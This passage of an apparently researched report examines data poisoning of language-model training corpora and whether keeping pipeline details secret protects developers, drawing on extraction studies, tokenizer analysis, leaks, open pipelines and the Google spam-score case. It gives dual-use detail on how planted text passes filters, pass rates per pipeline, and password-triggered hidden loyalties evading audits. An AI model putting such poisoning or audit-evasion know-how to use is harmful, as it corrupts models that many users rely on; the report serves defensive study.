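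Less widely spoken languages are a weak point. According to Pplware, when France 24 asked Microsoft's Copilot about a false report of a Danish student's death in Ukraine, it rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. Graf and colleagues expect pretraining to have a similar weakness, because an attacker needs less text to supply a large share of what exists in a small language. However, the effect is hard to predict from who built a model. *Friend or Foe* (2026) compared open-weight models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian and found that, when prompted in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented one resisted it most.

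The network's size has also led to its exclusion from at least one corpus. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing the network's domains from the training data, along with other sites under EU sanctions, and filtering Russian-language text by topic. Such a blocklist removes millions of articles at once, whatever their wording, and does not need to be secret, but it misses copies on other sites. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, warns that the network has placed material in several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may collect it for training. Closed developers do not publish their blocklists, so outsiders do not know which of these developers exclude the network.

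### Protest poisoning

Since January 2026, some opponents of AI have openly tried to poison training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that gives website owners links to a stream of faulty code for crawlers to collect. The project says on its website that it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told *The Register* that the participants work for major American AI companies. If that is true, some of them may know more about a closed pipeline than outsiders do, but Landymore doesn't mention the project using any inside information.

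A larger group, on Reddit, also started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews credits the group with once getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. As with the Pravda network, this shows an effect on search rather than on a trained model.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* explains that the movement wants future models to become less reliable. The poison's share of the corpus matters for this aim. If each of the 46,000 followers wrote 1,000 words, they would produce about 60 million tokens, or 0.0006 per cent of a corpus of 10 trillion, before filtering. Automated tools could produce far more. But a protest that recruits in public has to tell volunteers what to post or link to, and developers can read the same instructions.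 In January, Landymore considered it unclear how many sites would join and how easily companies could remove the poison. No published study appears to have measured the movement's effect on any trained model.

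## How pipeline details become known

In the previous section's worked example, an attacker who knew nothing about a pipeline needed about 50 times as many attempts as one who knew everything. A developer can count on that difference only while the details stay secret. Some details have already become public through the models themselves, leaks, lawsuits, and open projects that build similar pipelines.

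### Text that models repeat

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and users can sometimes get them to repeat it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tried to recover some of OpenAI's unpublished corpus from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. They could not compare outputs with the corpus itself, so they merged four public web corpora into a nine-terabyte collection and looked for outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with it. In a check with recent news articles, they had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens.

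Ordinary prompts extracted almost no memorised text from the chatbot. A prompting trick that made it drop its usual manner raised the rate about 150-fold, and $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 different passages. The researchers estimated that the model had memorised about a gigabyte of text that also appears in their collection. They told OpenAI about the trick three months before publishing it. It did not work on the other commercial models they tried.

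The passages came from novels, research papers, websites' terms of service and people's email signatures. Many were fragments of JavaScript, which Nasr and colleagues believe entered the corpus by accident because nobody had cleaned the pages properly. These fragments are rare evidence of how a closed developer's extraction step works. The evidence is one-sided, because the model can only repeat text that passed the filters. A passage the model never repeats may have failed a filter, or the model may have trained on it without memorising it.

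Extraction is a poor way for a poisoner to find out whether a particular text reached the corpus. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from a model, removed the last 50 tokens of each, and asked the model to continue them. It completed only 3.5 per cent correctly, although it had produced all of them before. The same test on planted text would usually fail even if the model had memorised the text. Researchers have also designed statistical tests of whether a given text was in a model's training data, but *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which many of these tests did little better than chance once developers had removed duplicates, as they normally do.

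Newer models still repeat training text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of well-known books and measured how much of the rest they could recover almost word for word. Their best runs recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. But most of their tests, which covered eleven books under copyright, recovered 10 per cent or less.

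This result is strong evidence that the text of some novels was in the training data, but the researchers needed a copy of each book to test for it. The result doesn't show whether a company licensed the book, bought it, took it from a pirate library or pieced it together from fan sites. It matters to authors and publishers but is nearly useless to a poisoner, who can't add text to a novel that has already been printed.

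### Proportions inferred from tokenizers

A tokenizer can reveal the broad proportions of a data mixture. Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single bytes, merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. It produces a list of merges whose order reflects how common each pair was in the sample. Even closed developers often publish their tokenizers, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their costs.

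The order of the merges depends on what was in the sample. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a combination typical of computer code, so this must have been the most common remaining pair at that point. Hayase and colleagues turned each merge into a set of inequalities. If *αᵢ* is the share of category *i* in the sample and *cᵢ*(*p*) is how often pair *p* occurs in text of that category, then the chosen pair *m* must satisfy

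Σ *αᵢcᵢ*(*m*) ≥ Σ *αᵢcᵢ*(*p*) for every other pair *p*.

Suppose that the pair "t" and "h" occurs 30 times in a passage of English and 5 times in an equally long passage of code, while the semicolon pair occurs 0 times in the English and 20 times in the code. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, and β is the share of code, then 20β must be at least 30(1 − β) + 5β, so code made up at least two-thirds of the sample. Further merges narrow the range. The inequalities never fit perfectly, because researchers have to count pairs in their own samples of English and code, so they look for the shares that violate the inequalities least. For a commercial tokenizer, this takes up to a day of computing.

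Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. For mixtures of five languages, their results imply a typical error of about 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 20 points for random guessing. Five sources of mostly English text, such as Wikipedia, books and web pages, were harder to tell apart, with a typical error of a little over one point. The error also depends on how closely the researchers' samples match the tokenizer's training data. In a test with ten languages, it rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points when they counted pairs in Wikipedia for a tokenizer trained on general web text.

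Researchers have analysed commercial tokenizers to estimate the mix of data used to train them, which the companies had not published. They estimated that code made up 62.6 per cent of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 57.5 per cent for the tokenizer of the first two Claude generations, while books made up 6.8 and 17.4 per cent respectively. GPT-4o's tokenizer was trained on an estimated 39 per cent non-English text, compared with 3.2 per cent for GPT-3.5's, and 68 languages each supplied at least 0.1 per cent of its data.

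The estimates describe the tokenizer's training data, though, and can be a poor guide to the model's, because a developer can train the two on different samples. Meta reported that about 82 per cent of the training examples for its first Llama model came from two sets of web pages. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer's data was only 11.3 per cent web text, about a seventh as much, and 23.1 per cent books. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer mainly on books.

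Tokenizers also become outdated evidence of what is in a training corpus, because developers reuse them for later models. OpenAI used GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5's for GPT-4, regardless of any changes to the corpus. Developers can also stop publishing their tokenizers, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

Even an exact estimate would help an attacker little, because it covers broad categories such as code, web text or French, and not the weight of the particular site or archive that contains the planted documents. An attacker who wanted to damage a model's answers in a small language might learn that the developer used very little text in it, but could have guessed that from how little text in that language the web contains.

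### Leaked lists and court records

The largest leak of crawl sources concerns Meta. In August 2025, Drop Site News' *A New List Reveals Top Websites Meta Is Scraping of Copyrighted Content* described an internal list of roughly 6 million websites, including 100,000 of the most-visited domains, that Meta had allegedly scraped to train its AI models. According to PPC Land, the documents show that Meta's crawler repeatedly revisited sites and permanently stored what it found. Capital Brief (2025) reported that Meta called the leak "bogus" but did not rule out having trained on the Australian news sites on the list.

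If the list is genuine, it reveals which sites Meta crawls in more detail than an EU summary would have required. Much of it is unsurprising, since an attacker could have guessed without the leak that Meta crawls the 100,000 most popular domains. The repeat visits are more useful to know about, because text that stays online for a few months will probably be there during one of them. This moves *c*, the share of chosen pages that the crawler fetches at a useful time, closer to one. However, the list contains sites, each of which can have millions of pages, so an attacker would still not know which pages Meta stored or which survived its filters.

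Contractors are another source of leaks. In July 2025 Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet from Surge AI, a company that supplies human workers to AI developers. According to the summary of the report in Price (2025), *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*, the spreadsheet listed the websites that workers should use or avoid while helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine* were among the permitted sources. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* quotes Anthropic's reply that the contractor had made the document without Anthropic's knowledge or involvement.

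The spreadsheet shows how a company can lose control of information about its data, although it concerned fine-tuning and does not show what is in Claude's pretraining corpus. Anthropic could not have protected a document it did not know about. A developer that outsources part of its pretraining pipeline, such as labelling the pages that train a quality classifier, takes on the same risk.

Companies also expose material themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left information about an unreleased model in an unsecured data store. It noted that AI coding tools, including Anthropic's own, make such mistakes easier to exploit, because they can search publicly accessible storage automatically and recognise patterns in file names that a person might miss.

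Copyright lawsuits have revealed more about books than about web pages. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 ruling described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and later bought and scanned printed ones, which fits the "acquired physical texts" in its EU summary. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the court record showed that Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries. Authors brought both cases to find out whether a company had copied their work. They have no reason to ask for a filter's threshold unless it helps prove copying, so these lawsuits will probably keep exposing sources much more often than filters. A company can also ask the court to seal any technical details that do come up.

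Employees who change companies take what they remember with them. A contract can forbid them to use it, but someone who has built a quality filter for one developer will probably build a similar one for the next, even without copying any code. Knowledge spreads this way among closed developers without becoming public. It would reach a poisoner only if a former employee published it, sold it or joined the attack. Someone who left a year ago would still know how the pipeline is organised, though not the thresholds and weights of the latest model. If the participants in Poison Fountain really work for major AI companies, as one of them claimed, some people with the relevant knowledge have already decided to attack, and keeping pipeline details from outsiders would not stop them.

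### Open pipelines as substitutes

An attacker may not need a leak if a published pipeline works in nearly the same way as the secret one. Four open corpora come closest to documenting how a large commercial pipeline works.

| Corpus | Who built it | What it shows an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Hugging Face | How to extract, filter and deduplicate Common Crawl; a later version adds scores for educational value |
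| DCLM | A group of universities and companies | A set of filtering rules and a quality classifier that other projects have reused |
| Nemotron-CC | Nvidia | How to combine classifiers, and how to rewrite web pages in bulk |
| Dolma 3 | Ai2 | Every step, including the weights of the final mixture |

Between them they cover crawling, filtering, rewriting and mixing. They cannot stand in for licensed text or for what a company's own crawler collects.

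There is little evidence of how closely closed corpora resemble open ones. The most direct comes from Nasr and colleagues, who looked for 494 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs in their collection of open corpora and, with a search engine, on the web. They found 70 in the collection and 150 on the web, so the open corpora contained a bit less than half of the text they could trace. A bigger collection might contain only somewhat more, since they estimated that doubling its nine terabytes would reveal about 20 per cent more memorised text.

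The open corpora also differed in how much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's memorised text they contained. The first Dolma corpus, the largest of the four, contained the most, and RefinedWeb contained the least. RedPajama, twice the size of RefinedWeb, added almost nothing that the others lacked. Nasr and colleagues infer that OpenAI's data was more like Dolma or the Pile, an older open corpus, than like RefinedWeb. The comparison dates from 2023 and covers a model that OpenAI has since replaced. It also relies on memorised text, which is often repeated across many sites, so any broad corpus will contain some of it. The overlap in less common pages could be much smaller.

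These figures concern which texts are in the corpora. Outsiders can only reason indirectly about whether the closed filters would make the same decisions as the open ones. Developers often build on each other's published tools, as Ai2 did with DCLM's filtering rules. Hayase and colleagues found that Meta, which keeps its corpus private, copied from a closed competitor when it built Llama 3's tokenizer, taking the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's tokenizer and adding 27,744 of its own. The open models Olmo and Pythia, and the DCLM project, used a tokenizer made for GPT-NeoX, another open model. A company that copies a published tokenizer to save time may well do the same with a published filter.

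Competition also pushes companies towards similar pipelines, because they test their models on many of the same benchmarks, and mixtures and filters that raise those scores should spread. Code made up an estimated 60 per cent of the data for both GPT-3.5's tokenizer and early Claude's, but the estimated share of books was more than twice as high for Claude's. GPT-4o's later tokenizer had an estimated ten times as much non-English text as either. Two companies with similar customers may choose similar proportions until one of them decides to serve a new market.

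Closed pipelines probably contain things the open ones lack. Closed developers can pay for far more experiments than Ai2 or Hugging Face, and their engineers can read the open projects' papers without publishing their own methods. xAI has gone to court over the value of keeping its datasets secret, and it would have little to protect if it had only reproduced FineWeb. OpenAI also generates training data with models that no open project can match. Open and closed pipelines probably have the same general structure but different classifiers, thresholds and rewriting instructions.

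How much a replica helps depends on how often it agrees with the original. Dolma 3's quality classifier passed 47 per cent of the pages with planted comments that reached it. If a closed developer's classifier made the same decisions, an attacker who could predict them would do about twice as well at this step as one who chose pages blindly. If its decisions were unrelated to Dolma 3's, the replica would not help. If the closed classifier passed only 10 per cent of pages, an accurate replica could give the attacker up to ten times as many successes, but a classifier that strict is also more likely to disagree with Dolma 3's more lenient one. An inaccurate replica can even hurt the attacker by creating false confidence, as happened in the malware experiment.

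Shared tools may also reduce the value of secrecy, even without a leak and regardless of how accurate any one replica is. If every developer used the same extractor and classifier, a text that got through one pipeline would get through all of them, and an attacker would no longer have to guess which company's practices to study. Secrecy protects a pipeline only to the extent that it differs from public ones.

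### Google Search as a comparison

Google has kept its ranking methods secret for many years, partly to make life harder for spammers. Like a closed developer, it collects text from the open web, scores it and discards most of it. A Google witness testified that the company crawls trillions of pages, and it tries to keep spam and duplicates out of its index, the database from which it selects search results. Website owners have much the same reason to study Google's filters as poisoners have to study OpenAI's.

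After a judge found in an antitrust case that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the US government asked him to make the company share some of this secret data with rivals. For each page in Google's index, the government requested measures of quality and popularity, the times when Google first saw and last crawled the page, and a spam score. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ordered Google to share those times and the spam score but not the measures of quality and popularity.

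The court made this division on competition grounds. It thought spam scores would help rivals avoid wasting effort on worthless pages. It considered the quality measures largely Google's own engineering, with little connection to the advantage Google had gained illegally. The government had not shown how far the popularity measure relied on user data. The court saw no need to decide Google's further argument that rivals could use quality and popularity to reconstruct its ranking. It added that Google had once shared comparable data with Yahoo Japan under a 2010 agreement.

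Google appealed and objected to sharing the spam scores. Its head of search, Elizabeth Reid, stated in an affidavit that "fighting spam depends on obscurity", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026). She warned that the signals would lose their value if outsiders knew them, and that spammers who obtained leaked scores could work out which sites Google trusts and misuse them. Reid has a commercial interest in the outcome, since the same data would help Google's competitors. Still, she claimed that Google's filters work only because outsiders do not know them, which no closed AI developer has publicly claimed about its training-data filters.

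The court tried to limit the danger without keeping the scores entirely secret. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (December 2025) accepted that rivals must meet security standards, undergo regular audits, requalify every year and sign a licence that forbids them to pass on the data without permission. The judge preferred yearly requalification to audits alone because an audit finds abuse only after it has happened. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that he had already limited the disclosure of index data to a single snapshot. This resembles Swire's idea of giving sensitive information only to chosen defenders, except that here a court chose the recipients, who are competitors Google would rather exclude.

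As of spring 2026, no rival had received any data. In May the judge refused to suspend the order during the appeal, because sharing was still at least months away and Google faced no immediate harm, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. The government must give 45 days' notice before sharing begins. Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December, as Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports. So nobody can yet tell whether sharing the data would cause the flood of spam that Reid expects.

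In 2024, internal documentation for Google's search systems accidentally became public, listing thousands of attributes that Google can store about a page. It did not give each attribute's weight in ranking, so outsiders learned much more about the design than about the settings. They also could not be sure which attributes were still in use. Search Engine Roundtable similarly warns that the court documents may not describe how Google Search works today.

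The court record also describes a signal that remained useful after it was published. Google's PageRank rates a page by the links that lead to it. The court called it "widely known", and a trial exhibit still describes it as an input to Google's quality score. PageRank measures how far a page is from sources that Google already considers good, and a spammer cannot change that distance just by knowing the formula. Its strength therefore does not depend on a secret design, as Kerckhoffs recommended. A developer of training data could use similar signals, such as whether reputable sites link to a page. A leak of those signals would do less harm than a leak of a classifier that reads only the page's own words.

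Another exhibit, published by the US Department of Justice, suggests that keeping signals secret can fail even without a leak, because a competitor can closely approximate Google's search engine without its ranking signals. Open corpora create the same weakness for a closed pipeline, since a copy that behaves like the original can be useful to someone who has never seen the original.

Secrecy should last longer in pretraining than in search. Spammers can constantly test Google's secrets by changing a page and watching its position in the results, while a poisoner waits months for a model and learns little from it. But a leaked filter may be harder to recover from in pretraining. Google can repair the filter after the damage begins and drop spam pages as soon as it notices them. A developer that repairs its filter in the middle of a training run may be too late, and one that finds poison in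 a trained model may have to train again.

### How long each secret is likely to last

The ratings below are judgements based on the cases in this section. "Low" means that outsiders can already learn or guess most of the information, "medium" means that they can approximate it, and "high" means that they would need a new leak for each new model. The first of the five unknowns has separate rows for sources and dates because information about them goes out of date at very different rates. Filters have three rows for the same reason.

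| Unknown | Durability of secrecy | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl sources | Low | Companies name Common Crawl themselves, broad crawls cover the same popular sites, and a leaked list stays useful because developers rarely replace their sources |
| Crawl dates | High until the crawl ends | Every model has new dates; outsiders can estimate the usual gap between crawl and release, but a precise date usually comes out too late to use |
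| Licensed corpora | Low for partners' names, medium for amounts | Publishers announce deals and lawsuits expose book collections; edited archives stay safe anyway, because outsiders cannot write to them |
| Design of quality filters | Medium | Open pipelines show the usual structure, and staff carry the rest between companies; a new classifier takes long to build |
| Filter thresholds | High | Developers can change them for each run or even during one, though knowing them adds little |
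| Poison detectors, where they exist | High if new for each model, medium if reused | Open quality filters are no substitute for them, but a leaked copy would let an attacker rehearse |
| Rewriting | Low for the practice, medium for its details | Published methods show how it works; the instructions and the choice of pages can change with each corpus |
| Data mixture | Medium for broad shares, high for single sources | Tokenizers reveal rough proportions, sometimes misleadingly; the weights of individual sources change between models and within a run |

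## What secrecy costs the defenders

Graf and colleagues argue that the open projects Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb should be easier to poison than closed ones, because their developers publish their exact sources and share their tools. An attacker could study both to get more text past the filters. But Graf and colleagues also write that how much the extra information helps "remains to be analyzed", and their simulated attacker gained nothing significant from running the public filters.

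### How much openness gives away

Knowing the pipeline may matter more for whole pages than for comments. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran text from Poison Fountain, the protest project described earlier, through copies of three public pipelines. The C4 pipeline kept 50.8 per cent of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0 per cent and DCLM's kept 0.1 per cent. Much of the gap comes from how strict the pipelines are with all text, since DCLM's kept only 0.2 per cent of ordinary crawled pages and C4's kept 15.3 per cent. An attacker who guessed the wrong pipeline could still misjudge the pass rate 500-fold, and publishing the pipeline removes that uncertainty.

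In the earlier worked example, knowing the crawl list was worth a factor of ten to the attacker, and knowing the mixture a factor of four. Ai2 publishes its mixture, which helps an attacker if the next mixture is similar. It reveals less about crawling, because a list of past Common Crawl dumps does not show which pages future dumps will contain. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked eight public addresses where people said they were serving generated text to crawlers. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored such text from only three.

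Openness also gives attackers feedback. Once Ai2 has published a corpus, anyone who planted text can search for it and, if it is missing, rerun the pipeline to see which step removed it. An attacker who fails against a closed model doesn't learn whether the text got into the corpus or which step removed it. This is probably the best reason to expect open-data models to be easier targets, although the feedback comes after the corpus is finished and helps only with the next one.

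| | Open developer | Closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can learn about the last corpus | Every source, filter and weight, and whether a particular text got in | Broad sources and dates |
| What an attacker can infer about the next one | A good deal, if the developer reuses its pipeline | What published pipelines suggest |
| Who can look for planted text | Anyone | Staff, and anyone the company admits |
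| Who can test a new filter on the real data | Anyone | The same people |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Ai2 all train on Common Crawl, so anything planted there can reach all three.

### Planted and suspicious text in open corpora

Anyone can run the searches that would help a poisoner. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used such searches to trace text from "crawler tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. They gathered addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit and looked them up in Common Crawl. The crawls from January to June 2026 held 564 different documents from three addresses, and 14 of those documents came from Poison Fountain.

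The researchers then searched two of the crawls in FineWeb, which together contain more than 443 million documents, and found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes. Common Crawl had stored 36 of the tarpit's pages in those two crawls. The researchers' copy of FineWeb's filters passed about 3 per cent of such pages, so they would expect to find about one.

One page of nonsense will not harm a model, and tarpits mainly aim to waste crawlers' time. Still, nobody outside a closed company could have compared the predicted pass rate with what actually got in. The comparison worked because the operators had announced their addresses, all three of which belonged to the tools' own developers. A poisoner who kept quiet would be much harder to find. Searching for known passages would not find Poison Fountain's pages either, since it generates new text for every request, so the researchers had to identify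 them from crawl records.

Other audits have measured text that nobody planted for AI models but that may still influence them. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb2. State media supplied less than 1 per cent of the English pages throughout, but the share of these state-media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The researchers attribute the sharp rise after 2024 to independent publishers blocking crawlers. They classified every outlet by its status in 2025, but the rise was similar with labels from 2022. State media supply a large share of all text in some small languages, including 17.8 per cent in Uyghur.

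Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, looked for spam in 11 open Chinese corpora. They trained a tokenizer on a small sample of each corpus to find recurring phrases, then sorted the phrases by subject. Pornography, gambling and other unwanted material made up between 0.50 and 83.38 per cent of the phrases they counted. These figures overstate its share of the whole text, because the researchers counted only phrases of three or more characters and most Chinese words are shorter. The five cleanest corpora tended to share many leftover phrases, which suggests that their developers' cleaning methods miss the same things. Sampling 0.25 per cent of a corpus made the audit 148 times faster with a relative error of about 4 per cent, so it would be practical for outsiders to repeat it on each new crawl.

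Outsiders can also write tests for later corpora. FineWeb2's developers could not check the filtering for each of more than a thousand languages, so they asked users to review it for the languages they knew. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an AI agent that did this review for Slovak, and proposes that communities contribute tests that developers can run on any future version.

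Searching for attacks produces many false alarms. When Google scanned Common Crawl for prompt injections, which are instructions on web pages meant to hijack AI systems that read them, most of the hits were harmless, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google found no sophisticated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. These attacks target AI systems that browse the web, not pretraining, but someone searching the same archive for poison would face the same difficulty, because articles that explain an attack often quote it.

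### Tracing an answer to its source

A user who gets a strange answer from an Olmo model can look for its source in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds passages of the answer that appear word for word in the model's full training data. For one Olmo 2 model, that data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a passage like a word in a dictionary. It then keeps the longest and rarest matches, about 23 for a typical answer, and shows up to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

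Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer. OLMoTrace also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how highly each ranked the true source. A model would often reword a planted belief too. Some poison would leave no match to find, since Bouaziz and colleagues taught models a response that appeared nowhere in the training text.

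A closed developer has its model's full training data, so its own staff can still run such a tool. But secrecy deprives the company of help from outsiders who would have run the tool and asked different questions.

### What outsiders cannot check in a closed corpus

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026) shows how much weaker the evidence becomes when the corpus is closed. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open corpus, and found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent, closely matched text coordinated by the Chinese state. The share was 24 per cent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then gave an open-weight model extra pretraining on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the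 time.

The researchers could not count documents for commercial models because the companies do not disclose their corpora, as the study's companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains. Instead, they gave the models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, which the models completed correctly 3 to 10 per cent of the time. They also compared answers in Chinese and English. People who did not know which language an answer came from judged the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* quotes the researchers' view that the cause is hard to establish because commercial models are so opaque.

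*Scam2Prompt* (2025) showed that commercial models sometimes write code containing links to scam sites in response to ordinary requests from programmers. Outsiders can report these links, but they can't see which training documents the model learned them from or whether the company has removed those documents from the next corpus.

Users of a closed model therefore have to trust that the company's staff looked for planted text and would act on it. They also have to trust the contractors who supplied data and the companies whose models rewrote it. A company with access to a corpus may not examine it well. Zhang, Tang and colleagues recall that after OpenAI released GPT-4o, researchers noticed that many of the longest Chinese entries in its tokenizer were phrases from spam, pornography and gambling sites. OpenAI's staff had the text that produced those entries and still released the tokenizer.

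Open developers require some trust too, since few people could afford to retrain Olmo 3 to confirm that Ai2 trained it on the published corpus. But readers can dispute what the developer did. *TildeOpen LLM* gives reasons for filtering Russian-language text, including that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects. Anyone who thinks the filter removes too much or too little can say exactly where.

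### Defences that do not need secrecy

The tamper-proof record of training data that Forethought recommends does not depend on secrecy. It would not stop a planted web page, but it would let a company find and remove the page later. FineWeb's ordinary metadata already allows this kind of tracing on a small scale. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used it to match the Nepenthes page to the exact second Common Crawl fetched it. Forethought thinks companies will more likely than not keep full records by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, but it has not tested the idea.

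Graf and colleagues have not tested the pipeline defences they suggest. Removing comments before extraction would work even against attackers who knew the rule, but developers would also lose genuine discussions. Developers could also give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account.

Comparing copies of a page from successive crawls would flag many good pages, since most new comments are harmless, and it cannot work on a page crawled only once. Ai2 currently does nearly the opposite by keeping the most recently crawled of several near-copies, including whatever visitors have added. Carlini and colleagues came closest to a test when they used past edits to estimate how much vandalism a delay would keep out of Wikipedia's snapshots.

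Developers could also check whether text is correct. An attacker who knew about such a check would have to plant true statements and working code, which would defeat the purpose of many attacks. Current filters are no substitute for this check. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that StarCoder2, a public pipeline for computer code, kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. When they read a sample of the Poison Fountain code, 66.5 per cent of the files contained errors such as faulty logic or misused functions. Language models are not yet reliable enough to clean a corpus by finding such errors. When the researchers tested six of them, the models' agreement with human reviewers was between 0.16 and 0.57, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, while the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92.

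Auditing the finished model depends more on secrecy than the other defences do. Forethought believes that today's audits could probably catch a model that always pursued a hidden loyalty, but that a model that did so only after a password would be very hard to catch. Attackers could also rehearse against a known audit, so Forethought suggests restricting knowledge of audits inside the company. Waight and colleagues ran a simple audit of this kind by comparing commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. The comparison detected a bias but could not identify the text responsible.

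### Between full secrecy and full openness

A closed developer could show its pipeline and corpus to auditors or regulators in confidence, much as the court in the Google search case planned to share spam scores with approved rivals. It could give vetted researchers a small read-only interface for searches, samples and statistics instead of a copy of the corpus, like the interface that gave an agent its only access to Slovak FineWeb2. This would allow far more scrutiny than an EU summary, and attackers would learn nothing unless an auditor leaked information.

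The best objection is that a few approved auditors cannot replace an open community. Researchers studying state media, Chinese spam and crawler tarpits each looked for something different, and a single auditor would have to think to look for all of them. The public would also have to trust the auditor's report without being able to repeat the work. Admitting many more researchers would reduce these problems but increase the risk that a poisoner gets in and searches for their own text.

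A developer could instead publish the details late, for example when it retires a model. By then nobody could add anything to that corpus, and outsiders could examine it. However, people would have used the model throughout the delay, and if outsiders then found poison, it would be too late to protect them. Open publication does not guarantee quick discovery either. Common Crawl fetched the Nepenthes page in early 2025, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reported it in late 2026. Late publication would also help attackers if the developer still used the same filters, so it works best for a developer that replaces its filters between models.

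As a remaining compromise, companies could publish their methods and keep only the thresholds secret. This resembles Kerckhoffs's division between a public system and a secret key, and companies might accept it because rivals could not copy the corpus exactly. But a threshold matters less to an attacker than to outside researchers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could predict that about one of the 36 tarpit pages would reach FineWeb because they had FineWeb's exact rules and cut-offs, and they needed the corpus itself to confirm the prediction.
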